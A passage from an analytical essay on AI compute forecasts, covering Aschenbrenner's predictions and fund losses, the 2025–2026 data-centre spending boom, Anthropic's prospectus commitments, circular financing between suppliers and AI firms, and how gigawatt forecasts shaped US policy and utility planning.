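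His revenue forecast did worse. Jamie Harris had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay against the evidence available in March 2026 (*How did Leopold do*, 2026). The best candidate to reach $100 billion a year of AI revenue was then at about $60 billion. Even if that figure had kept doubling every six months, it would have reached only about $85 billion by the end of June. Companies were therefore spending more than Aschenbrenner had predicted and earning less from AI.

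Aschenbrenner was right that electricity would become a bottleneck, but he thought developers could build large gas-fired plants in about two years and treated the supply of turbines as a manageable problem. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that waits for the largest turbines have reached six years and that manufacturers had sold out through 2027. A turbine ordered in 2026 with a six-year wait would arrive in 2032, two years too late for the 100-gigawatt cluster he forecast for 2030. Dubach also cites 22% growth in data centres' use of grid power in 2025, whereas Aschenbrenner expected AI's power demand to roughly double every year. The rates aren't directly comparable, because the first includes ordinary data centres and excludes electricity generated on site, but the gap is wide.

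The fund nearly failed even though the spending forecast held, because it had bet on share prices, which depend on the profits investors expect. Once a share price reflects a forecast, the forecast can come true without the price rising further. After a gain of 439% in six months, prices probably already reflected much of Aschenbrenner's forecast. The spending he had correctly predicted also worried investors in July, because they couldn't see the revenue that would pay for it. Without loans, the fund could have waited for prices to recover. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* makes the same diagnosis.

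The hedge fund manager Cliff Asness joked to The Free Press that "you never go full Kelly". The Kelly criterion is a formula for the share of one's money to bet so that it grows fastest in the long run, and it works only if the bettor knows the odds. For a bet that pays even money and wins 60% of the time, the right stake is 20% of the bettor's money, which then grows by about 2% per bet. A gambler who thinks the chance of winning is 75% will stake 50% instead and lose about 3% per bet in the long run, even though he is right that the bet is favourable. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran similarly argues in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* (Knab, 2026) that conviction leads investors to concentrate their money and borrow too much.

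The collapse is therefore evidence that Aschenbrenner was overconfident about share prices, but weak evidence about how much compute anyone will build. His earlier gains are also weak evidence about future compute, since they show that other investors came to share his optimism, some of them perhaps because of him.

### Money where his mouth is

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and a friend of Aschenbrenner's, defends his double role as forecaster and fund manager. Douglas told Sharon Goldman that the fund was a way to gain a credible voice in finance, and described Aschenbrenner's approach as "literally putting my money where my mouth is". A spokesperson said that almost all of Aschenbrenner's net worth was in the fund. Unlike an essayist, a fund manager who makes a wrong forecast loses money, and investors see the results every quarter.

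Critics, including some of Leopold Aschenbrenner's former colleagues at OpenAI, thought he had turned an essay about the dangers of AI into a sales pitch. A fund manager who owns AI shares profits when other people believe AI will grow, whether or not they're right, and can sell before anyone finds out. Some critics agreed with most of his predictions but still disapproved of him using them to raise money.

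The fund gave him a real reason to be accurate, but only about part of what he had forecast. His returns depended on share prices over the next few months or years, not on whether anyone builds a 100-gigawatt cluster in 2030. Most of the money at risk was also other people's, since the management firm and people connected with it owned only about 4% of the fund in March 2026. Readers also couldn't infer his current position from the essay. In September 2025, a little over a year after he had hinted that Nvidia and TSMC were cheap, the fund held options that would gain if either fell. The options may have been insurance for its other holdings, but a reader who had bought the two shares on his advice couldn't tell whether they were.

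Aschenbrenner's record is mixed evidence on whether he inflated his forecasts to attract investors. His forecast for investment in 2026 was about a third too low, which would be odd if he was inflating his numbers. But his revenue forecast proved too optimistic, and revenue mattered most to anyone deciding whether AI shares were worth their price.

Aschenbrenner told investors in his July letter that he had removed all borrowing from the portfolio. By November he was discussing new loans with banks and considering raising more outside money in 2027, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026).

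## The data-centre boom of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, when Aschenbrenner's fund was less than a year old, Sam Altman published *Three Observations* (2025), a much shorter case for spending more on compute. It starts from the claim that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". The resources are mainly training compute, data and the compute that runs the finished model. Altman added that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, so people use much more of it, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

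### What the logarithm implies

A base-10 logarithm goes up by one each time a quantity grows tenfold. If Altman is right, increasing resources from $100 million to $1 billion adds as much intelligence as increasing them from $10 billion to $100 billion.

| Resources | Intelligence (arbitrary units) | Cost of the last unit gained |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 8 | |
| $1 billion | 9 | $0.9 billion |
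| $10 billion | 10 | $9 billion |
| $100 billion | 11 | $90 billion |

Under this rule, steady progress requires spending that grows exponentially. An extra dollar spent at the $100 billion level adds a thousandth as much intelligence as one spent at the $100 million level. Intelligence rises by 0.6 units a year when resources grow fourfold a year, and it stops rising when they stop growing.

MacKenzie thinks the word "log" should give readers pause, because it means diminishing returns. Suppose each extra unit of intelligence multiplies a model's cost by ten. If it also multiplies the model's value by ten, value keeps pace with cost, and the thousandth billion is as good an investment as the first. If it only doubles the value, a model three units more intelligent costs 1,000 times as much but is worth only eight times as much. Altman's answer is that value grows faster than exponentially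 with intelligence. The multiplier on value would then keep rising, so it would eventually pass ten and stay above it.

Altman gives no measurement of that multiplier and no unit for intelligence. The scaling laws he cites describe prediction error, and under OpenAI's 2020 formula each tenfold increase in computing reduces that error by slightly less than the one before. From a starting loss of 2.66, three tenfold increases reduce it by 0.29, 0.26 and 0.23. There is therefore some evidence for his claim that intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, but very little for his claim about value, which the case for investment depends on.

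MacKenzie suggests two reasons why companies keep spending anyway. Many people in the industry think the best model will take most of the market even if its lead is small, and some hope that small improvements will suddenly add up to AGI. He suggests that logarithmic returns alone might make spending decline slowly, as each new model disappoints a little more than the last. But fear of missing out tends to keep a bubble inflating until some event, perhaps a minor one, bursts it.

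### From projections to contracts

On 21 January 2025, 19 days before Altman's essay, OpenAI, the software and cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced Stargate at the White House. The venture, OpenAI's largest building plan, would spend $500 billion on AI data centres over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Elon Musk replied that "they don't actually have the money". Altman denied it, but the $500 billion was a target, and nobody had yet raised it. By September OpenAI said it had planned sites for nearly 7 gigawatts, at a cost of over $400 billion.

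The targets became contracts in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years, another $250 billion from Microsoft and $38 billion from Amazon. These commitments totalled about $588 billion, or about 45 times OpenAI's annual revenue at the time. OpenAI also made deals with Nvidia, AMD and the chip designer Broadcom that set targets in gigawatts.

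That October, Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* described the boom as a series of bets on exponential growth in the technology, in demand for it, and in the supply of chips, power and data. A company that signs a five-year compute contract makes all these bets at once, and its supplier can then show the signed contract to others.

The clearest case is Oracle, which in September 2025 reported a backlog (contracts signed but not yet fulfilled) of $455 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier. Its shares rose 36% in a day. About two-thirds of the backlog came from OpenAI, so the total mostly reflected one loss-making customer's expectations about its own growth rather than broad demand for AI computing. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds later that month. By mid-November its shares had lost the whole gain, as investors worried about how much Oracle would have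 to borrow and whether OpenAI could pay.

OpenAI signed its contract with Oracle on the forecast that future customers would cover the cost. Oracle counts the contract as future revenue, which helps it sell bonds. It then orders chips, Nvidia's sales rise, and analysts raise their estimates of Nvidia's future sales, which Goldman Sachs uses to work out its capex figures. Each order is genuine, but anyone who treats the contract, the bond sale, the chip orders and the analysts' estimates as four separate signs of demand is counting OpenAI's forecast four times. UUNET's managers were in a similar position in 1997, when internet providers ordered capacity in advance because they expected traffic to grow very rapidly.

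### What Anthropic's prospectus says about compute

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, which includes the prospectus that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. A prospectus promotes the shares, but investors can sue the company if it misleads them, so Anthropic's contains far more warnings than the deck it showed investors in 2023.

The prospectus says that Anthropic's work depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Press totals for the compute Anthropic had already promised to buy ranged from $542 billion to $750 billion, partly because some left out leased chips. Anthropic then published its own total, which was $895.4 billion on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*)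 and $900.9 billion eight days later.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027 and a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. Payments therefore average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate, which is slightly less than it owes in the first year.

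Some of the commitments are less binding than the total suggests. inter.capital reports that either side could leave Anthropic's May 2026 contract with Musk's company SpaceX, worth $1.25 billion a month, on 90 days' notice. But *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether it uses it or not. Anthropic's customers have promised it far less. Most pay for what they use and can leave with little or no notice, and in June they were contractually bound to spend only about $10.8 billion. Anthropic has promised its suppliers roughly $83 for each dollar its customers have promised to Anthropic. In its prospectus, Anthropic concludes, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly".

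In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained that the company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little computing capacity and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said it therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If it sticks to this, Anthropic should have about a 90% chance, by its own forecast, of being able to afford its orders.

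So far Anthropic has committed to too little compute. In the third quarter it had to buy $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year ones. Rijo reports that this was one of two main reasons Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. The shortage is better evidence of demand than any backlog, because customers were already paying for the output. But it doesn't show that $900.9 billion is a safe amount to promise. Anthropic estimates the 10th percentile itself, and because its revenue has grown twelvefold in a year, it has little experience of slow growth on which to base the estimate.

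Serving customers also accounts for a minority of the spending. By Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026 on running models for customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. Belief in scaling has the most influence over the research and development spending, because customers' usage can't determine the size of the next training run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The 2023 deck contained a similar warning that latecomers would never catch up.

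### How Amazon's money comes back to Amazon

Amazon invests in Anthropic, buys from it and is one of its main suppliers. Between 2023 and 2025 it invested $8.0 billion through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In April 2026 it committed up to $25 billion more, in a deal that also gave Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's own chips. Anthropic promised the same month to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology, according to anintent.pages.dev.

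Suppose Amazon invests $10 billion in Anthropic, which spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon records the investment as an asset, so it doesn't reduce profits. When the money comes back, Amazon records $10 billion of sales. If the service costs $6 billion to provide, Amazon reports an operating profit of $4 billion, though no money has come in from outside. Amazon now has $6 billion less cash and holds Anthropic shares that it bought for $10 billion. Whether it is better off depends on what those shares are worth, which in turn depends on whether Anthropic can get others to pay it.

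Most of the money is not circular, because Amazon's $33 billion investment covers at most a third of the $100 billion and the rest has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. Suppliers in many industries finance their buyers, and Amazon could rent the data centres to another company if Anthropic failed. But that failure would probably happen when other AI companies were also cutting back, so Amazon would lose part of its investment and its backlog when the capacity was hardest to rent out.

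Chip makers can support a buyer without investing in it. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone were arranging about $36 billion of debt for a new company that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom, which helps design the chips and supplies them, was to support their residual value by covering some of the lenders' losses if the used chips sold for less than expected. This support allows lenders to be less certain that demand for AI compute will last. If demand collapsed, Broadcom would lose new orders and also owe money on chips it had already sold.

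In a September 2025 letter of intent, Nvidia proposed to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently estimated that a gigawatt cost $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's products. For each $10 billion it invested, Nvidia could therefore expect about $35 billion of sales, and OpenAI would still have to find at least $40 billion elsewhere.

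### The spending record to late 2026

Published totals for AI capital spending differ mainly because they cover different companies. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds up the 2026 plans of Amazon ($220 billion), Alphabet (up to $205 billion), Microsoft (about $170 billion), Meta (up to $145 billion) and SpaceX (up to $88 billion), for a total of up to $828 billion. Other counts include Oracle instead of SpaceX. The research firm TrendForce adds four Chinese companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

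| Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX | Up to $828 billion | | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle | $755 billion | $1.09 trillion | Wachter and Wachter |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion | Telecompaper |

TrendForce's figure of $957 billion for 2026 is 106% higher than its figure for 2025, and the firm expects a further rise of 60% in 2027. It had previously forecast a 50% rise for 2027, so the higher growth rate alone adds nearly $100 billion to that year's forecast.

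Earlier forecasts were too low. MacKenzie cites an August 2025 estimate by the investment bank Morgan Stanley that the world would spend $2.9 trillion on data centres from 2025 to 2028. By TrendForce's figures, nine companies will have spent about that much by the end of 2027, although some of that capital spending is not on data centres.

These totals are in dollars, so they rise when chips get more expensive as well as when companies buy more of them. Higher prices alone can therefore make a forecast of spending come true, but not a forecast of compute. One way to check for this effect is to compare the spending with the capacity it pays for. 赵 (2026), in *数据中心扩张急刹车*, reports that the bank Barclays expects annual additions of data-centre capacity outside China to grow by over 100% in 2026 and about 35% in 2027, reaching about 25 gigawatts that year.

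In 2026 capacity and spending both roughly double, which suggests that most of the extra spending goes on more equipment. In 2027 spending grows by 60% and new capacity by only 35%, so each new gigawatt costs about 19% more. Higher prices, more powerful chips, or early payments for capacity that opens in 2028 could each account for much of that gap. The comparison is rough because TrendForce counts Chinese companies and Barclays excludes China.

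### DeepSeek and the first test

If investors' belief in the forecasts sustains the spending, a sudden loss of belief should reduce it. The first test came in the week after the Stargate announcement. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, which could compete with OpenAI's best public model on many reasoning tasks. DeepSeek said the final training run for R1's base model had cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. If good models needed so little compute, the forecasts of demand for chips might be far too high. On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion, more than any company had ever lost in a day.

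The spending plans went up. Meta stood by the $60–65 billion for 2025 that it had announced the previous week, and in April it raised the range to $64–72 billion. In early February Alphabet announced $75 billion, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion, up from $83 billion. Stargate went ahead. Nvidia's shares passed their earlier peak that summer. MacKenzie writes only that DeepSeek "temporarily threatened" to puncture the bubble.

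Executives argued that cheaper AI would increase demand for compute, and Altman made the same argument in his essay, published 13 days after Nvidia's fall. The argument holds only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price drops to a tenth and people use 20 times as much, total spending doubles, but if they use five times as much, it halves. The history of computing gives some reason to expect the larger increase in use. Still, a forecaster who expects companies to buy more chips whether models need more compute or less should be able to name some evidence that would lower the forecast, and Altman doesn't name any in his essay.

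The episode is a weak test of whether the boom depended on investors, because Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could pay for their 2025 plans largely out of the cash their businesses generated. They didn't need Nvidia's shareholders to stay calm. It does show that the companies themselves kept believing in compute growth despite serious evidence against it.

### The falls of October 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the companies needed outside money much more. In the third quarter, four of the five in Quiroz-Gutierrez's count, all except Microsoft, had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on buildings, equipment and other capital investments than their operations brought in.

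AI shares had already fallen sharply in July. On Thursday 29 October Alphabet's shares fell about 12%, their worst day on record, after the company reported a deeper cash shortfall and kept to its spending plans. The next day, partly because of a poor sales outlook from Intel, the Nasdaq index fell 2.9% and the companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion of market value. Many investors now feared that AI companies were buying too many chips, whereas in the DeepSeek episode the fear had been that the companies would need fewer. Announcements of more spending had begun to make some investors less willing to fund it, which means the forecasts can also be self-defeating.

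The largest companies still raised what they needed. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports that in the same week SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. Together these come to $160 billion, about a fifth of the five companies' planned capital spending for the year. Microsoft said its capital spending would accelerate.

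Anthropic's share sale three weeks later also went well. Two days before trading began, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave a price range of $70–78 a share. The shares sold for about $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed 17% higher on their first day, while US indexes hit seven-month lows, Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Investors had become more selective, but many were still eager to fund a company that had promised to spend $900.9 billion, mostly on compute.

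Neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, did worse. Ma reports that their borrowing costs soared. In December, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence cut their forecast of neocloud capex for 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion, according to 中财网's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). They also cut their forecasts for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by 2%. They now expect capex growth to slow from about 40% in 2027 to a high single-digit rate in 2028.

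*Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026) connects the cut with rising interest rates. According to the Taiwanese portal Yam, Mandeep Singh, one of the analysts, said that until mid-2026 builders had accelerating demand, early contracts for power and customers, and eager lenders. He said nearly all of these conditions had since weakened. Barclays had also predicted a slowdown in October, but it blamed physical limits and tighter financing, and said demand had not disappeared.

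The lower forecast for neoclouds is the best sign so far that lost confidence can reduce construction, because these companies depend heavily on borrowing. Lenders will also read the forecast, and any who charge CoreWeave more because of it will help make it come true, although lenders had raised their rates before the analysts cut their numbers. A shortage of money is a harder explanation to apply to Microsoft, the only one of the five big spenders with cash left over. Yam's report attributes the lower forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon partly to politics, because US policymakers turned their attention to tighter control of data-centre construction after the November midterm elections.

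## Compute forecasts as arguments for power, land and permits

A data centre needs money from investors, a grid connection from a utility and a building permit from officials. Utilities and officials plan in gigawatts, so AI companies and policy researchers convert compute forecasts into electricity forecasts before presenting them to policymakers in Washington.

### From chips to gigawatts

The conversion starts with a number of chips, say one million of Nvidia's H100s. Nvidia rates each at up to 700 watts. Their servers also contain ordinary processors, memory and fans, so Nvidia's eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. The building uses more power for cooling and loses some in its wiring. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total power divided by the power that reaches the computing equipment. A modern site might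 have a PUE of 1.2.

| What draws the power | Calculation | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 1,000,000 × 700 watts | 0.70 |
| Complete servers | 125,000 × 10.2 kilowatts | 1.28 |
| Whole site | 1.275 gigawatts × 1.2 | 1.53 |

The site needs more than twice as much power as the chips alone, even without counting the switches that link the servers. Better cooling would help only a little, since the site would still need 1.40 gigawatts at a PUE of 1.1. Aschenbrenner allowed 1 gigawatt for the same amount of computing in 2026, which makes sense if newer chips do more work per watt.

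A power forecast for later years also has to assume how fast those ratios will change, so it can be badly wrong even if the compute forecast behind it is right. According to Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the power they draw has grown 2.2-fold. More efficient chips and longer runs, which spread the same calculation over more days, reduced the yearly growth in power by a factor of about two. If they reduced it by a factor of only 1.5, power would grow threefold a year, and after five years the largest run would need almost five times as much as the 2.2-fold rate implies.

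### Three sets of numbers for Washington

In January 2025 the research institute RAND, which does much of its work for the US government, extrapolated the growth in AI chip production. RAND's summary of the study, *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), estimates that AI data centres worldwide could need another 10 gigawatts in 2025, 68 gigawatts in total by 2027 and 327 by 2030, which is about a quarter of US generating capacity. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* quotes RAND's condition that the chip supply keeps growing exponentially. It also quotes RAND's forecast that a single training site could need up to 1 gigawatt by 2028 and 8 by 2030.

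The 2027 figure looks about right so far, or slightly high. Barclays forecasts 25 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity outside China in 2027. Together with the growth rates it gives, that implies at most about 53 gigawatts added over 2025–2027. This total includes computing unrelated to AI, but leaves out China and everything built before 2025.

Anthropic's *Build AI in America*, published in July 2025, estimates that the US alone will need at least 50 gigawatts of power for AI by 2028. Anthropic based this partly on outside estimates for 2028: 56 gigawatts of AI computing equipment in the US from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, 117 gigawatts for AI worldwide from RAND, and 74–132 gigawatts for all US data centres from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The US accounts for almost half of the world's data-centre power use, and half of RAND's figure is also more than 50 gigawatts.

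Anthropic then based an estimate on individual training runs. It expected to use a 2-gigawatt site for one run in 2027 and a 5-gigawatt site for one in 2028. Four or five American companies with similar needs would require 20–25 gigawatts for training. Anthropic notes that many experts expect inference, meaning the use of finished models, to require at least that much additional power.

The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND extrapolated chip production and Berkeley Lab started from equipment shipments, so both would be wrong if chip orders fell. The 5-gigawatt figure comes from AI developers' own plans. Anthropic also defined the 50 gigawatts as what the US must have to keep its lead in AI, so the number partly reflects what Anthropic wants to happen.

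Berkeley Lab's range measures data centres' capacity. The laboratory expected them to consume 7–12% of US electricity in 2028, an average of roughly 37–66 gigawatts. It doubled this to estimate capacity, because it assumed that data centres use about half of their capacity on average. Utilities have to plan for the peak, but multiplying the top of the range, 132 gigawatts, by the hours in a year would overstate the electricity used by a factor of two.

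*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) with Epoch AI, put AI's power demand at 5 gigawatts in 2025 and over 50 by 2030, according to S&P Global. Anthropic's figure of 50 gigawatts was for 2028. EPRI, a research body funded largely by utilities, had less of a stake in the forecast than Anthropic. Reaching 50 gigawatts by 2028 would take growth of about 115% a year, compared with 58% to reach it by 2030. The two-year difference matters to a utility because building a data centre takes about that long.

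OpenAI asked for much more in October 2025, when its chief global affairs officer, Christopher Lehane (2025), urged the White House science office to set a national target of 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. The US had added 51 gigawatts in 2024 and China 429, a difference he called the "electron gap". The target covers ordinary growth in demand and the replacement of old power stations as well as AI, and Lehane does not derive it from a number of chips in his letter.

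| Source | Largest training site | Total |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | 1 GW in 2028, 8 GW in 2030 | 117 GW for AI worldwide in 2028, 327 GW in 2030 |
| Anthropic | 2 GW in 2027, 5 GW in 2028 | At least 50 GW for AI in the US by 2028 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 4–16 GW in 2030 | Over 50 GW for AI in the US by 2030 |
| OpenAI | | 100 GW of new US capacity a year, for all uses |

OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) gives total US capacity as 1,251 gigawatts, so its target would add 8% a year. The comparison with China is weaker than it sounds because most of China's new capacity was solar and wind, and over a year a solar farm produces about an eighth to a quarter of its rated output. In his letter, Lehane also asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and cited an internal OpenAI analysis in which the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure adds more than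 5% to GDP over three years.

### How much the official texts relied on forecasts

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, according to MeriTalk. The recommendation, the first of 32, contains no forecast of compute or power. The commission shared the forecasters' sense of urgency but based its argument on rivalry with China. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that everyone seemed to be heading towards AGI and the US had to get there first.

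President Biden's order of 14 January 2025, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), described AI's electricity needs as "set to surge" but gave no figure. It told the Defense and Energy departments each to look for at least three sites on federal land where companies could have AI data centres running at full capacity by the end of 2027. In his *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025), Biden described these as "gigawatt-scale" data centres that developers would build at their own expense, along with enough new clean power to run them.

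The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025), issued with the order, lists estimates of power use from the banks Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo, EPRI and the Energy Department next to its case for faster permits. It adds that "internal forecasts by leading AI developers" suggest even greater power use. PBS's *Biden signs executive order that seeks to grow artificial intelligence infrastructure* quotes Tarun Chhabra, the official who presented the order, as expecting leading developers to want training sites of up to 5 gigawatts by around 2028.

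In September 2024, the press reported that OpenAI had pitched 5-gigawatt data centres to the White House. Anthropic later used the same 5-gigawatt figure in a report advising the government, and cited the expectations of leading AI companies as support. Everyone who used the figure may have had good reasons to believe it, but a reader who saw it three times would not have three independent estimates.

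RAND's study came out about two weeks after Biden's order, too late to have prompted it. Anthropic published its report on 21 July 2025, two days before President Trump's permitting order and AI Action Plan, so it can't have done much to shape them either. But the White House could have heard the report's argument earlier, because in March Anthropic had asked it to set a target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by 2027, a year sooner than in the July report. Insurance Journal's *White House Unveils Sweeping AI Action Plan to Boost Development* (2025) reports that the plan's drafters spent months collecting detailed input from AI companies.

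The published texts contain no forecasts. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argues in its infrastructure chapter that AI requires "vastly greater energy generation than we have today", but gives no figure. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the order signed the same day, offers financial support, federal land and quicker environmental reviews to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts.

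Much of this resembles what Anthropic requested, with the large exception of power sources. Anthropic wanted developers to be free to choose any source, and thought solar, batteries and geothermal might be the cheapest over the next few years. The order lists equipment for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but omits solar and wind. That choice followed Trump's energy policy, and the number of gigawatts would have been the same either way.

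The July order also revoked Biden's order and its clean-power conditions, but kept the idea of using federal land and speeding up permits. Two administrations that disagreed about most energy policy drew the same conclusion about AI. This suggests that no single forecast was decisive, although both administrations had consulted the same industry. By October, OpenAI was pressing for something the administration already supported. Trump had promised in July that the country would build as much new capacity as China that year, according to E&E News' *Trump's AI plan meets a stressed American electric grid*. Based on the 2024 figures, that would have required about eight times the usual American additions.

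### How requests become load forecasts

Federal orders can open land and shorten reviews, but local utilities decide how much power to plan for. A developer might ask a utility to connect 500 megawatts. The request starts as an enquiry, moves to a paid study of whether the utility's lines can carry the load, and eventually becomes a contract. Planners forecast demand by giving each project a probability and a start date based on how far it has progressed, then adding the resulting load to the demand they expect from everyone else.

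Early requests cost little, so developers file several. Suppose a company wants one 500-megawatt data centre and asks four utilities about sites. If each utility gives the project an even chance, each adds 250 megawatts to its forecast, and together they plan for 1,000 megawatts when the company will build 500 at most. Each would have to use a probability of 25% to bring the total down to 500, but each sees only its own queue. Duplication can also happen when nobody files twice, since three property developers may each request power for a site they hope to lease to the same technology company.

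In July 2025 Ohio's regulators let AEP Ohio, the utility that serves Columbus, require new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the power they had reserved for up to 12 years, whether they used it or not. Requests fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that much of the queue was not serious. Some of the 17 gigawatts withdrawn may have been real projects that moved to cheaper states, but customers who fully expected to use the power had little reason to leave.

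By the end of 2025, large customers had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts to the main Texas grid, whose record demand is about 85. Texas had passed a law that summer requiring such customers to disclose similar requests elsewhere in the state. Nationally, the consultancy Grid Strategies estimated that utilities were planning for about 90 gigawatts of data-centre growth by 2030, while market analysts forecast about 65.

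Utilities have little incentive to correct the excess. Regulators usually let a utility earn a return on what it invests in lines and power stations, so shareholders benefit when regulators accept a high forecast. The utility will also be blamed for a blackout, but customers may never notice surplus capacity.

Jonathan Koomey, who has studied computers' electricity use since the 1990s, co-wrote a guide to these forecasts, the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (2025). In *New report out today*, Koomey (2025) gives three reasons the forecasts are uncertain: AI systems are getting more efficient, demand for AI services is unpredictable, and factories can make only so many chips. The limit on chips can serve as a check on a national forecast. If utilities together expect more data centres than chipmakers could fill, some won't open on time. Nvidia paid for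 the guide, which is a little surprising given how much it gains from high forecasts.

### Who pays if the demand does not come

Suppose a utility with two million customers spends $2 billion on lines and substations to serve a group of data centres, and must recover $200 million a year. If the data centres open, their payments can cover the cost. If they don't, and no contract obliges the developers to pay, regulators may charge the cost to the utility's other customers, at about $100 each per year. Minimum payments like those in Ohio reduce this risk but don't remove it, because the contracts last about 12 years and the equipment lasts 40.

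Customers can also pay before anyone builds anything. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois and for Washington, DC, holds auctions in which power station owners commit to making their plants available in a future year. Under the auction rules, PJM uses its forecast of peak demand to decide how much capacity to buy, so a higher forecast raises the price whether or not investors believe it.

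*White House unveils sweeping AI action plan to remake grid* (Marshall, 2025) reports that, the day before the Action Plan, PJM announced a record auction cost of $16 billion for the year from June 2026. The cost had been $2.2 billion two years earlier. PJM's independent market monitor attributed roughly $7 billion of the $16 billion to data centres, including some that existed only in the forecast. Retiring power stations and changes to the auction rules also raised the price.

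Higher bills, noise, and the use of land and water have made data centres unpopular. The tracking group Data Center Watch counted $98 billion of projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025, though delayed projects may still go ahead elsewhere. Tucson's city council voted unanimously against one large project that August, and Microsoft gave up a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, in October. This opposition shows how a power forecast can be partly self-defeating, by alarming the people whose consent the builders need.

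Microsoft responded in January 2026 by promising to cover the full cost of its power, and in March several of the largest technology companies signed a similar pledge at the White House. In *Covering electricity price increases*, published in February, Anthropic promised to cover the increases that its data centres cause for consumers. It also repeated the forecast of 50 gigawatts, but said they would be needed "over the next several years" instead of by 2028.

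### The forecast of 1999

People have made alarming forecasts of computers' electricity use before. In May 1999, the energy consultant Mark Mills and the lawyer Peter Huber wrote in Forbes that it was reasonable to expect half of the US electric grid to power the digital economy within a decade. Mills had estimated that the internet already used 8% of US electricity, and that all computers and related equipment used 13%. He had published these estimates through the Greening Earth Society, a group funded by coal interests, and the Forbes article advised America to dig more coal.

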